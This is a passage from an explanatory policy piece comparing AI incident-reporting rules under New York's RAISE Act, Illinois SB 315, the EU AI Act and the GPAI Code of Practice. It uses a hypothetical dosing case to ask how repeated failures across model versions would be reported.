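New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and an amendment in early 2026 brought it closer to California's law. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72-hour period can start before the developer reaches a conclusion, because facts that support a reasonable belief are enough to start it, so a company can't gain time by delaying its conclusion.

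New York's RAISE Act sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer that reported the same failure five times, on time, wouldn't owe a penalty for the repetition, because the higher maximum is for breaking the Act again. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which starts in 2027.

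The European Union's rules cover much smaller harms, because serious harm to one person's health can count. They apply only to the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission's AI Office began enforcing them in August, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The AI Act has a separate reporting rule for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for those systems until December 2027 or August 2028.

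The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for general-purpose AI (GPAI), comes closest to addressing recurrence. Suppose version 3 reached the public and the man was injured, as in the original dosing case. If he lived in Europe and the developer had signed the code, the developer would have to report his injury within 15 days of learning that its model was involved. It would then have to update the report at least every four weeks and file a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must include an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns that the developer detected in its monitoring, including near misses, so the version 1 complaints would belong there. But the code covers only patterns that the developer detected, so a developer that closed the ticket and stopped looking might have nothing to add.

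Another part of the code requires a developer to update its risk report on a model if something has seriously undermined its reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. One example is a serious incident or near miss involving "the model or a similar model", and an earlier version could well qualify as similar. The code also lets a developer cover several similar incidents in one report if they happen within the reporting deadlines, so they might at least be seen together. That wouldn't help in the original dosing case, because the man was injured more than eight months after the first complaint.

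*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and how they had changed their practices in response. A developer with a failure-class register could answer both questions quickly. It could also volunteer the information by naming, in each report it files, the failure class and every earlier version affected.
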